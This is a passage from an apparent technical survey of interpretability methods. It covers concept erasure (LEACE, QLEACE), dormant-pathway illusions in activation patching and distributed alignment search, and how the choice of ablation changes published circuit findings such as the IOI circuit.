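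The control for mean projection is too lenient. Forty-one random directions out of 768 carry little of the activation, and removing them left a cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.83 for the targeted directions. A larger edit would probably do more harm whether or not it removed grammar. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a better control for its LEACE experiments on BERT, matching the random erasure to the targeted one by energy instead of by number of directions. It also reports that erasing negation improved the model's ranking of sentence pairs on average across the deeper layers, apparently because this removed a misleading pattern of similarity. At layer 6, however, the erasure lowered accuracy from 59% to 45.7%.

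Comparing mean projection with LEACE is more informative than comparing either with random directions. Both edits hid the grammatical relation equally well, since a linear probe recovered it only 14.33% of the time after either one. But mean projection lowered BERT's accuracy by 14.6 percentage points, while LEACE lowered it by only 7.3. Roughly half of the effect of mean projection therefore can't come from losing linearly readable information about grammatical relations. That half probably comes from losing other information that lay along the same directions, or from false values like those in the worked example. The gap was smaller for fine part of speech, where mean projection lowered accuracy by 28.7 points and LEACE by 23.2.

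The gold-label control points the same way:

| Accuracy with gold labels added | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 87.06% | 92.23% | 96.56% |
| Mean projection | 96.75% | 96.81% | 96.80% |
| LEACE | 96.58% | 96.83% | 96.79% |

The labels didn't fully repair the damage from INLP for the first two properties, which suggests that INLP had removed other useful information. But to add the labels, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues had to alter the part of the model that predicts words. Without the labels, the altered model scored below 6% for every method, and with them it mostly scored higher than the intact model. Some of the recovery may therefore come from the new predictor.

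The choice of erasure method can also change the layer at which an effect appears. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, INLP did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE did little damage before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. INLP removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. A researcher who used only INLP would probably have concluded that BERT uses part of speech mainly in its middle layers.

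### Erasing with the label in hand

Once fitted, the edits described so far apply the same function to every activation without using the input's class, so they can't add information about the concept that wasn't there. A researcher who knows the true label of every input can make an even smaller edit. *Oracle LEACE*, a method from the research group EleutherAI, predicts each activation from its label by linear regression and subtracts the predicted deviation from the mean. For a concept with separate classes, this shifts each class so that its mean matches the overall mean. Although this removes all the information available to linear predictors, EleutherAI warns that it can increase the information available to nonlinear ones.

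For example, suppose that an activation is a single number and that two classes are equally common. In class A the number is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and in class B it is 0, 1 or 2 with equal chance. The class means are 0.5 and 1, and the overall mean is 0.75. The edit adds 0.25 to every number in class A, giving 0.25 or 1.25, and subtracts 0.25 from every number in class B, giving −0.25, 0.75 or 1.75. The means now match, but the classes no longer share the values 0 and 1, or any others. A predictor with a lookup table can now identify the class every time, whereas before the edit it could be right at most two thirds of the time. Ordinary LEACE, which has no access to the label, would have replaced every number with 0.75.

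Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, found the same effect in real networks while testing whether networks can still learn to classify images without the simplest differences between classes. They extended the theorem about means to polynomial predictors. A predictor that can multiply two coordinates together can use differences in variance and correlation as well as in means. Preventing this requires the classes to have equal means and covariance matrices. QLEACE, their quadratic version of LEACE, achieves both with the smallest possible edit, but it applies a different transformation to each class.

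In one dimension, QLEACE subtracts the class's mean, rescales the class to a common standard deviation and adds the overall mean. Suppose that pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and that two equally common classes have means 0.2 and 0.6 and standard deviations 0.1 and 0.3. The targets are then a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2:

class 1: x → 2(x − 0.2) + 0.4 = 2x

class 2: x → ⅔(x − 0.6) + 0.4 = ⅔x

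Class 1 can now take values from 0 to 2, but class 2 only from 0 to ⅔, so any value above ⅔ must come from class 1. With many pixels, the possible images form a high-dimensional cube, and QLEACE stretches and skews it into a different shape for each class.

Quirke and Belrose trained networks on the edited images and measured how hard the classes were to learn. The score is the area under the learning curve, and a higher value means the network needed more data. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with each pixel standardised.

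| Network | Unedited | LEACE | Label-free variant | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward network | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.68 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.08 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 1.67 |

QLEACE made learning much harder for the two simple networks, but ConvNeXt, a modern image network, learned the edited images far more easily than the originals. On CIFAR-10, both ConvNeXt and Swin, another modern design, at first learned more slowly with QLEACE than with any other method. After about 16 passes through the data, their loss dropped sharply and ended lower than on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring and attribute it to the class-specific shapes that QLEACE leaves behind. Backfiring doesn't require a sophisticated network, since it occurred in all their two- and three-layer feedforward networks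 on another image set.

These networks could learn the new signal, whereas an ablated model is frozen, and its layers may not respond to a shape they have never encountered. Backfiring therefore shows only that the label is present in the edited data. The risk is larger if a researcher trains a probe on the edited activations to check the erasure, because the probe can learn the signal the edit added.

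The label-free variant applies the same transformation to every image, so it can't inject the label. It first applies LEACE, then projects out the directions in which the classes' covariances differ most from the average, which leaves some of the quadratic information in place. In most cases the images were easier to learn than after LEACE alone, and in the table ConvNeXt learned them more easily than the originals. Since the edit can't have added information about the classes, it must have made the existing information easier to use. Quirke and Belrose suspected that removing high-variance directions had partly normalised the data, but their test of this was inconclusive. They also tried adjusting the images directly by gradient descent until the means and covariances nearly matched. This never backfired, but it doesn't produce a function that can be applied to new inputs.

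### The limits of erasure

Linear erasure isn't enough for ablation, because the MLP blocks that read an activation are nonlinear. They may recover a concept that no linear predictor can detect, as the small network did after INLP.

Equal means over a whole dataset also don't guarantee equal means within parts of it. If women's activations lie above men's in one profession and below them in another, the differences can cancel overall. Ravfogel and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that gender might then still be readable among nurses alone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) measures this effect in image embeddings of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. After LEACE erased one attribute, a predictor could still read it with a score between 0.86 and 0.90 when the other attribute was known, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original leakage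 remained. A linear predictor given the second attribute reached only 0.579 on one of the image models, so most of the remaining information seems to be nonlinear.

Removing a concept completely means making the edited activation R statistically independent of it. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much other information can then survive. Write I for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and H(A | z) for the uncertainty about the activation that remains once the concept is known. The edit has access only to A, so

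I(R; A) = I(R; z) + I(R; A | z) = 0 + I(R; A | z) ≤ H(A | z)

If four activations are equally common, two for each value of the concept, then A carries 2 bits and the concept accounts for one of them. At most 1 bit can remain after an edit that fully removes the concept. An edit reaches this limit by mapping one activation from each class to a state r₁ and the other two to r₂.

This works because both classes split their probability the same way. If the second class had probabilities ¾ and ¼, the same mapping would leak the concept, since r₁ would be more common in that class. The edit could prevent this by randomly sending the more common activation to r₂ a third of the time. Both states would then be equally common in both classes, but R would no longer fully identify the original activation. The analysis finds erasure functions that reach the bound when the classes' probabilities are rearrangements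 of each other. It assumes a finite set of possible activations, each belonging to one class, so applying it to real models requires estimating the probabilities.

This kind of perfect erasure may be useless as an ablation. The mapping can pair activations from the two classes in any way that matches their probabilities, and the output states can be arbitrary codes. A new classifier could be trained to decode them, but a frozen layer would process them with its existing weights, and the theory doesn't limit how much they could distort its output.

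Other methods keep the edit closer to the original activations but have to remove much more. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, search for an orthogonal projection after which the whole distribution of activations, and not just its mean, looks the same for every class. They tested it on BERT's representations of short biographies, trying to erase gender and keep profession:

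| Dimensions kept | Accuracy at predicting gender | Accuracy at predicting profession |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Chance | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Orthogonal projections had to remove more than 600 of the 768 dimensions to bring a nonlinear predictor close to chance. Thoroughly erasing one concept this way therefore comes close to ablating the whole component. LEACE needs to remove only one dimension to block linear predictors, and Belrose and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy on profession from 79.3% to 77.3% in a similar test.

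Newer methods may reduce this damage. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduces a method that reshapes the activations gradually instead of in one step, and reports a better trade-off between erasure and damage than earlier methods. It also reports that erasure does less damage in more capable models, whose representations separate concepts more cleanly. But Belrose and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that no practical method can block every nonlinear predictor without serious damage, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an activation could contain the concept in encrypted form.

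*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains an encoder to turn an activation into a code that is independent of the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the activation from the code plus a value for the concept. This makes the difficulty for ablation explicit. The code is the erased representation, but a frozen network can't use it because its layers take activations in their usual format. The decoder restores that format but needs a concept value to do so. A researcher can supply the true value, which undoes the erasure, or a different one, which gives the rest of the network false information.

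## Can an intervention work through a pathway the model does not normally use?

Instead of erasing a concept, a researcher can overwrite it by copying an activation's coordinate along one direction from a donor input:

A(x) + (v · A(x′) − v · A(x)) v

Here v is a direction of length 1 and x′ is the donor. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the patch can make the model give the donor's answer even if the model does not store the concept along v. The patch can do this by activating a dormant pathway, a route through the network that is inactive on normal inputs but affects the output under an intervention.

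The risk is greater because researchers rarely pick v by hand. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts v by gradient descent to make copying along it produce the donor's answer as reliably as possible, regardless of why that direction works.

### A direction made of two useless halves

Patching along v can change the output only if the coordinate along v differs between the two inputs and later layers respond to a change along v. Makelov and colleagues point out that v can get these properties from two separate directions. One is causally disconnected: it varies with the input but does not affect later layers. The other is dormant: it would affect later layers if it changed, but it hardly varies on normal inputs.

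Their example is a network with three hidden neurons. It takes a number x, computes h = (x, 0, x) and outputs

y = 2h₂ + h₃

so the output always equals the input. Neuron h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ carries the signal. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and the donor is 5.

| Patched from the donor | Hidden activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
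| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the coordinate along v is 1/√2 for the original and 5/√2 for the donor, so the patch adds 4/√2 times v, which is (2, 2, 0). The difference in coordinates comes entirely from h₁, but the patch puts half of the change in h₂, which has a weight of 2, so the output rises by 4. The patch leaves h₃ at its old value. Patching h₁ or h₂ separately has no effect on the output.

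The intervention is most effective when v is an equal mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions. If v makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, the change along the dormant direction is proportional to cos α sin α, which is largest at 45°.

### The illusion in GPT-2 small

Now suppose that h₃ is the residual stream, which bypasses the layer that contains h₁ and h₂. Patching this whole layer gives h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 0, and the output stays at 1. Patching only along v still changes the output to 5, so patching part of the layer has a large effect even though patching the whole layer has none.

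Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern on the IOI task. They studied the MLP block in layer 8, which lies between the S-Inhibition Heads that write the repeated name's position and the Name Mover Heads that read it. Earlier work had found no significant contribution from this block. They used DAS to find a direction in the block's 3,072 hidden neurons that controls which name the model outputs. They then patched along this direction between prompts that differ only in the order of the two names.

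The block's output matrix maps the 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input don't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues could therefore split v into a part that the matrix ignores and a part that it uses. They did the same for a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, counting as ignored whatever the main Name Mover Heads don't use to compute their attention. The first score below is the fall in the logit difference as a share of its original value.

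| Patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its readable part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its ignored part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its readable part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its ignored part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the ignored part, and patching the whole block makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual stream direction passes both tests. Makelov and colleagues also compared how far apart the two kinds of prompt lie along each part of the MLP direction. The ignored part separated them much more clearly, as we would expect if the readable part is dormant.

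Their most convincing check used a block with random weights. They trained a direction on the random block's hidden neurons, then added the resulting change in that block's output to the real block's output. The logit difference fell even more than with the original direction. A random block can't have learned anything about names, so the effect seems to depend on where the block sits rather than what it computes.

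Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in every MLP block that lies between two communicating components. The signal in the residual stream makes the block's hidden activations differ between inputs, and the output matrix can write in the direction that the later component reads. They found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL, where patching one direction could make the model output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location.

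They concede that the facts also fit another description, in which the block contains two subspaces that both carry the name's position and normally cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. They can't rule this out for a particular block, but they find it hard to believe that it holds for every block on such a path.

### Illusion or discovery?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a convincing example of such an illusion would be interesting evidence of "latent causal structure", and that the test for illusions can reject a direction that everyone considers correct.

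Their counterexample is h₃ in the three-neuron network. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), and the component of (0, 0, 1) along them is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching only along that component moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so h₃ keeps 20% of its effect and fails the test. By the same calculation, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40%.

This result depends on leaving the readable part at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, would make h₃ look even worse. In this network, rescaling makes h₃ look better, because the readable part of either direction then points exactly along the output weights and patching along it gives 5. The test no longer rejects h₃, but it doesn't detect the illusory direction either.

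Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their example. If we rotate the axes of the hidden layer, the illusory direction can take over the role of h₃, so calling only h₃ real assumes that neurons are the right units. In GPT-2, the corresponding rotation would have to mix the MLP block's neurons with the residual stream. They consider this mixing unnatural because different kinds of component seem to do different jobs.

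Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They regard switching 4.2% of answers as a null result. In their own run, the intervention switched about 4% of answers when applied to the MLP block and 70% when applied to the residual stream. They add that a fall in logit difference can exaggerate a tiny change. If the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, so one component can matter even if changing it alone doesn't switch the answer. Wu and colleagues also object that, in the factual recall experiments, each direction was fitted to and tested on the same single pair of facts. This criticism seems fair.

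The two sides agree on most of the measurements and on how the effect arises, but they disagree about what a successful patch is evidence for. A dormant pathway is a real property of the network, so a patch that works through one shows what the model can be made to do. The patch is misleading as evidence of how the model normally does the task, and the experiment with random weights makes it hard to see the direction as something the block learned. The two sides overlap, since Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

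### Switching on a silent neuron

An intervention can also activate a dormant pathway when its direction wasn't trained. Grant and colleagues give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Their intervention adds the difference between two class averages to an activation, a common way to push a model from one answer to another.

The example has four inputs, h₁ to h₄, and three neurons. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

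n₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

n₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

n₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the three neurons add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural states. These average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B, so the intervention adds the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a B state.

| State | Activation | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | Answer |
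|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 1, after the addition | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 2, after the addition | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention gives the expected answer in both cases, so a researcher who looked only at the answers couldn't tell them apart. In case 2 it works through n₁, which the network also uses for natural A states. In case 1 it works only through n₃, which is inactive on all four natural states.

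In case 1, moving the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states removes the effect. That mixture is the A average, which activates no neuron and produces the answer B. Replacing a natural A state with the average over A inputs would also produce B, so mean ablation could destroy an answer that all of those inputs share.

### Harmless changes and delayed ones

Grant and colleagues call a divergence from natural states harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect the rest of the network, or more generally if it doesn't affect any later computation that the researcher's claim is about. Whether a divergence is harmful therefore depends on the claim. For example, a change inside a layer that cancels out before the layer's output wouldn't affect a claim about the output, but it could invalidate a claim about how the layer computes that output.

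Some changes do nothing in one context and alter the answer in another. To show this, Grant and colleagues extend the ReLU network with a third answer, C, and a number c that stands for the context. The scores become

A: n₁ + n₂ + 0.5n₃

B: 0.25

C: n₃ + c − 1

with ties going to A. In case 1, the intervention sets n₃ to 0.5, so A and B tie at 0.25 and C gets c − 0.5. If c is 0, the network answers A and the experiment looks successful. If c is 0.9, C gets 0.4 and wins. On natural states n₃ is zero, so at the same c the score for C would be −0.1. The intervention has made the network sensitive to a context that it would otherwise have ignored. Ruling out such effects would mean testing every possible context, which is infeasible.

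Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move activations from their natural distribution: adding mean differences, replacing activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features), and a variant of DAS. All three moved activations further than natural samples differ from one another, but this alone doesn't make conclusions drawn from these methods wrong.

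### Training interventions to stay closer

To reduce the divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the loss that trains the DAS direction. For each patched activation P, they average natural activations from inputs that have the properties P is now supposed to represent. With C as that average, the counterfactual latent loss is

½‖P − C‖² − ½ cos(P, C)

which is lowest when P matches C in both length and direction. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this term reduced the divergence without lowering the share of patches that gave the intended answer.

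On artificial data with ten classes, a modified version of the loss, applied only to the directions that carry the relevant variables, cut the divergence along those directions from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy stayed above 99% with either loss. The directions found with the modified loss also transferred better to classes outside the training set.

The loss penalises harmless and harmful divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues say that reducing the distance doesn't guarantee that every dormant pathway is gone. They have no general way to identify harmful cases, and they tested the modified loss only in simple settings. The target C is also a problem because it is an average, and their own ReLU network doesn't classify the average of its natural A states as A.

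Liu and Chen penalised distance in later layers instead of at the patched activation. In GPT-2 small with planted pathways, this penalty cut the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on those pathways from nearly all to under 5% on the pronoun task. The penalty helped much less when they also barred DAS from the directions that normally carry the answer. Patches then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of the successes still relied on the planted pathways.

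### How common are dormant pathways?

Liu and Chen planted such pathways and showed that DAS readily finds them. When the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, 81–100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on that pathway in all four models. On subject–verb agreement, the share was 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B but at most 7% in GPT-2 small, apparently because the natural signal there was strong.

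To look for natural examples, Liu and Chen reran successful patches in unmodified models while keeping every later MLP neuron they examined within its range on natural inputs with the same answer. If this weakened the decision by more than a typical natural margin, they counted the patch as relying on abnormal activity. At most 0.8% of successful patches from standard interventions did. They also barred DAS from using its first direction and the direction along which activations vary most. None of the 2,232 resulting successes in Pythia-6.9B relied on abnormal activity, but 49 of 154 on the agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B did.

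These low rates are only partly reassuring. In models with planted pathways, the test detected 80–94% of the misleading successes when individual neurons took values outside their usual range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of values was unusual. Liu and Chen also patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions than inside MLP blocks.

### When a part moves the output more than the whole

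Even without a dormant pathway, a trained direction can exaggerate how much of an effect comes from the network. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare learned directions with a baseline that requires no training, copying the donor's whole activation at the same place.

Let Δ be the difference between the donor's activation and the original, and let w be the gradient of the output, which says how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. If the later computation is roughly linear, then

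effect of the whole patch = w · Δ

effect of a patch along d = (w · d)(d · Δ)

For a full set of perpendicular directions, the separate effects add up to the effect of the whole patch. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back. The largest effect that a single direction can have is

½(w · Δ + ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖)

and the direction that achieves it lies halfway between w and Δ.

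In the three-neuron network, patching from 5 into 1 gives Δ = (4, 0, 4) and w = (0, 2, 1). Patching the whole activation changes the output by 4, but patching along the best single direction changes it by about 8.3. If the residual stream carries h₃ instead, the layer has Δ = (4, 0) and w = (0, 2). Patching the whole activation then has no effect, while patching along the best direction changes the output by 4. That direction is the equal mixture from the illusion, so the illusion is an extreme case of the same geometry.

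DAS is usually trained with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the probability of the donor's answer rises. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. At the last state before the output, copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the input. DAS exceeded that effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where a single direction clearly could exceed it, and its typical effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times as large, depending on the model. When they changed only the loss, to target the effect of copying the whole activation, DAS typically came within about 3% of that effect.

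In six smaller models, DAS had a larger effect than the whole patch at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. At 4,300 of them, DAS changed the output even though the whole patch had no significant positive effect, alone or together with another region. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the entire input. Much of the excess effect of DAS came from changes in the attention patterns of later heads. Freezing those patterns removed 58% of the total excess, but only 10% of the total effect of the whole patches.

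Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend that researchers who report a learned effect also measure the effect of the whole patch at the same place, and attribute any excess in the learned effect to the training objective. If the whole patch has no effect, the learned effect shouldn't count as evidence that the model uses that place. But an excess doesn't prove that a direction is wrong, since the residual stream direction that passed Makelov and colleagues' tests also had a larger effect than the whole patch (140.7% versus 123.6%).

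### From patching to ablation

The three-neuron example also applies to projection ablation. Take the version in which the layer holds (x, 0), the residual stream carries x past it, and the output is 2h₂ + x. Zeroing the whole layer doesn't change the output. Projecting out (1, 1)/√2 turns the layer's activation into (x/2, −x/2), and the output becomes −x + x = 0 on every input. This happens because the projection writes −x/2 into the dormant neuron h₂, which cancels the signal in the residual stream. The direction therefore looks indispensable, even though removing the entire layer has no effect.

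Restoring the mean doesn't help, because the output then always equals the average input, μ, as if the model had lost all information about x. A direction chosen from class averages would avoid the error here, because the averages differ only along h₁, which later layers ignore. But the ReLU network shows that interventions based on class averages aren't always safe either.

Makelov and colleagues found some evidence of the same mechanism in a real model, GPT-2 XL. They approximated edits that change a fact with a projection ablation, but let the length of v vary so that the ablation could subtract more or less than the exact coordinate. In layers 20–35, this approximation closely matched an established method for editing facts in a model's weights. When they removed the part of v that the MLP block's output matrix ignores, the edit almost completely stopped working. Subtracting along a direction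 can therefore insert a new answer, at least when a researcher has designed v to do so.

The comparison with the whole also partly applies to mean ablation. If Δ is the difference between a component's average and its current activation, the same sum holds to first order, so the effects of restoring the mean along perpendicular directions add up to the effect of ablating the whole component. If ablating a single direction does more damage than ablating the whole component, that should raise the same suspicion as a learned patch that exceeds its baseline.

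But the baseline is less reliable for ablation. Copying every activation in a layer from a donor of the same length reproduces the donor's run exactly, so we know that the network produces the effect. Ablating a whole component offers no such guarantee, because the component is never absent in a natural run. Tanyel and Ayvaz say that their numbers don't apply to ablation, and that ablation still needs its own reference.

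Dormant pathways can also have the opposite effect and cause an ablation to miss a component that the model normally uses, as the backup heads do on IOI.

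## Which published circuit findings changed when the ablation changed?

Changing the ablation can change a circuit's score, the connections that a search selects, or the conclusion that researchers draw about the model. Any of these changes could occur because one ablation adds information or because one removes more than the other. A changed result alone therefore doesn't show that a replacement added misleading information.

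### Changes in the score

Miller and colleagues compared seven circuit studies from 2020 to 2023 and found that no two used the same method. The studies differed in whether they ablated whole components or single connections, whether they treated each token position separately, and which replacement values they used. To see how much these choices matter, Miller and colleagues varied the test on three published circuits without changing the circuits themselves.

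Miller and colleagues' main case is the 26-head indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had measured its 87% recovery by mean-ablating whole heads and following the token positions that the circuit specifies. Recovery rose substantially when Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole heads. It fell when they ablated at every token position. It also fell when they resampled from three-name prompts instead of averaging over them, although this difference was significant only for whole heads. Depending on the combination of these choices, the circuit could score above 100% or below 0%.

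When Miller and colleagues ablated connections and followed the specified positions, the median was well above 100%. They find this concerning because this test best matches the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who described the circuit in terms of connections and positions.

A score can exceed 100% without false information if some of the ablated connections normally reduce the model's margin in favour of the right name, because deleting them raises that margin. The replacements could also be adding something that favours the right name, and these tests can't distinguish between the two explanations.

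The comparison of replacement values says more about added information. Miller and colleagues also found that recovery under mean ablation rose steadily with the number of three-name prompts in the average. If V is the variance of the activations across these prompts, then

average over n donors = true mean + an error with variance V/n

With n = 1, this is resample ablation, and as n grows it approaches exact mean ablation. The clean prompt's names are missing from the replacement for every n, so losing them can't explain the trend. As n grows, the replacement contains less content specific to particular donors. Wang and colleagues used about seven prompts per template, which would leave about a seventh of the variance in their averages, so the 87% may be slightly too low.

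If the later layers were linear, the donors' content should mostly cancel out over many prompts, since it is as likely to favour one name as the other. The lower scores therefore suggest that later components respond to that content nonlinearly. This fits Li and Janson's account of spoofing, but Miller and colleagues didn't measure spoofing directly.

The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then computed the percentage. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives much higher figures. Suppose the intact model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 98%, but the average of the two ratios (75% and 1,000%) is 538%. On single prompts, Miller and colleagues saw recoveries of tens of thousands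 of percent. The circuit also scored higher on prompts in which the repeated name came first. A circuit can therefore score near 100% on average even if it doesn't match the model at all on many prompts.

Miller and colleagues next examine a circuit that Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) found in a four-layer model without MLP blocks. The model completes the documentation of a Python function by naming the next parameter. Heimersheim and Janiak had resampled whole heads and counted how often the model ranked the correct name first. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the circuit did much better with mean values than with resampled ones. They suggest that Heimersheim and Janiak would have trusted their circuit less if they had resampled connections, and perhaps more if they had replaced connections with mean values.

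Added information may explain this. The donor prompts use a separate set of variable names, so a resampled activation can promote one particular wrong name, whereas an averaged activation spreads its support over many. But the circuit may also be incomplete. Its scores changed considerably when Miller and colleagues kept its components active only at the specified token positions, and they take the low scores as a sign that the components contribute significantly at other positions.

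The remaining case shows directly that ablation can add information. The language model Pythia-2.8B has to complete sentences such as "Phil Simms plays the sport of", and the test considers only football, baseball and basketball. Mean-ablating the entire model gave about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing, but resampling the entire model gave 0%. The published circuit also scored 0% when Miller and colleagues resampled everything outside it, though it scored far higher when they used mean ablation instead.

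Losing information can't lower accuracy from 33% to 0%, because being wrong every time requires some information about the right answer. Here, the choice of donors supplies that information. Each donor prompt names an athlete from a different sport than the original athlete's, and resampling the whole model reproduces the donor's run, so the output is always the donor's sport, which is wrong. A donor chosen at random would have shared the original athlete's sport about a third of the time, and accuracy would have stayed near 33%.

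By the strict definition this is a partial ablation, since the donor depends on the current prompt. If the three sports are equally common, knowing the donor's sport narrows the right answer from three possibilities to two, a gain of log₂ 3 − log₂ 2, or about 0.58 bits. The replacement therefore contains a false answer and some true information about the right one. Miller and colleagues add that the 0% result doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the sport and didn't claim to have the full circuit.

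Scores can also change depending on what researchers count as outside the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters for circuits that copy a word from earlier in the prompt. In the largest model, they tested the connections that their search had selected for every kind of input. Accuracy was 12.4% when they resampled all other connections, but 97.4% when they left intact every outgoing connection of the components involved. They call the second test source-level evaluation and say it is standard in most circuit studies.

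Most of that gap probably comes from useful computation that the extra connections perform and the circuit leaves out. The gap ran the other way for the IOI circuit, which scored higher when the test kept only its own connections. But the IOI score is a logit difference, which can exceed the intact model's, whereas accuracy can't exceed 100%.

### Changes in the selected connections

Researchers rarely know a trained model's true circuit, so they can't easily tell whether a search has missed part of it. Some tests therefore use compiled models, which are small transformers whose weights a tool called Tracr generates directly from a short program. Conmy and colleagues (2023) scored three search algorithms on two of these models, and the scores depended on a mismatch between ablations.

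One of the compiled models, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of characters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w" the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4. An MLP block in the first layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages these marks. To average only over the characters so far, the head also needs each character's position, which it gets through a direct connection from the input.

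The connection carries a vector for the character plus one for its position, t(x_j) + p(j), as at the start of GPT-2's residual stream. The head uses only p(j).

| Replacement on the connection | What the head receives | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | t(x_j) + p(j) | None |
| Activation from a donor x′ | t(x′_j) + p(j) | None |
| Zero | 0 | The head loses the positions |

The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

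Conmy and colleagues included the position connection in the reference circuit they graded against, as zero ablation requires. But the algorithms they graded all used resampling or an approximation of it. One of them, ACDC, works backwards from the output and removes each connection whose ablation changes the output by less than a threshold. Resampling the position connection doesn't change the output, so ACDC removes it, and Conmy and colleagues counted this as an error.

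When Miller and colleagues graded the algorithms again with an answer key based on resampling, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. In the original comparison, the other two algorithms were also at a disadvantage because they scored whole components, and a connection between two important components can be unimportant. Miller and colleagues changed those two algorithms to score connections before comparing the two answer keys, so only the key differed within their experiment.

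The two ablations give different results here because ablation leaves some information in place, not because it adds false information. Miller and colleagues conclude that overlap with a known circuit is a misleading measure if researchers found that circuit with a different ablation. More generally, they conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task.

A trained model shows a similar dependence. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained an encoder-decoder transformer with 58 million parameters on ten string-editing operations. Six are unary and change a single string, for example by reversing it. Four are binary and take two strings, for example to join them. For each operation, the search learned which individual neurons to keep and which to ablate, balancing how closely the output matched the full model's against how many neurons it kept.

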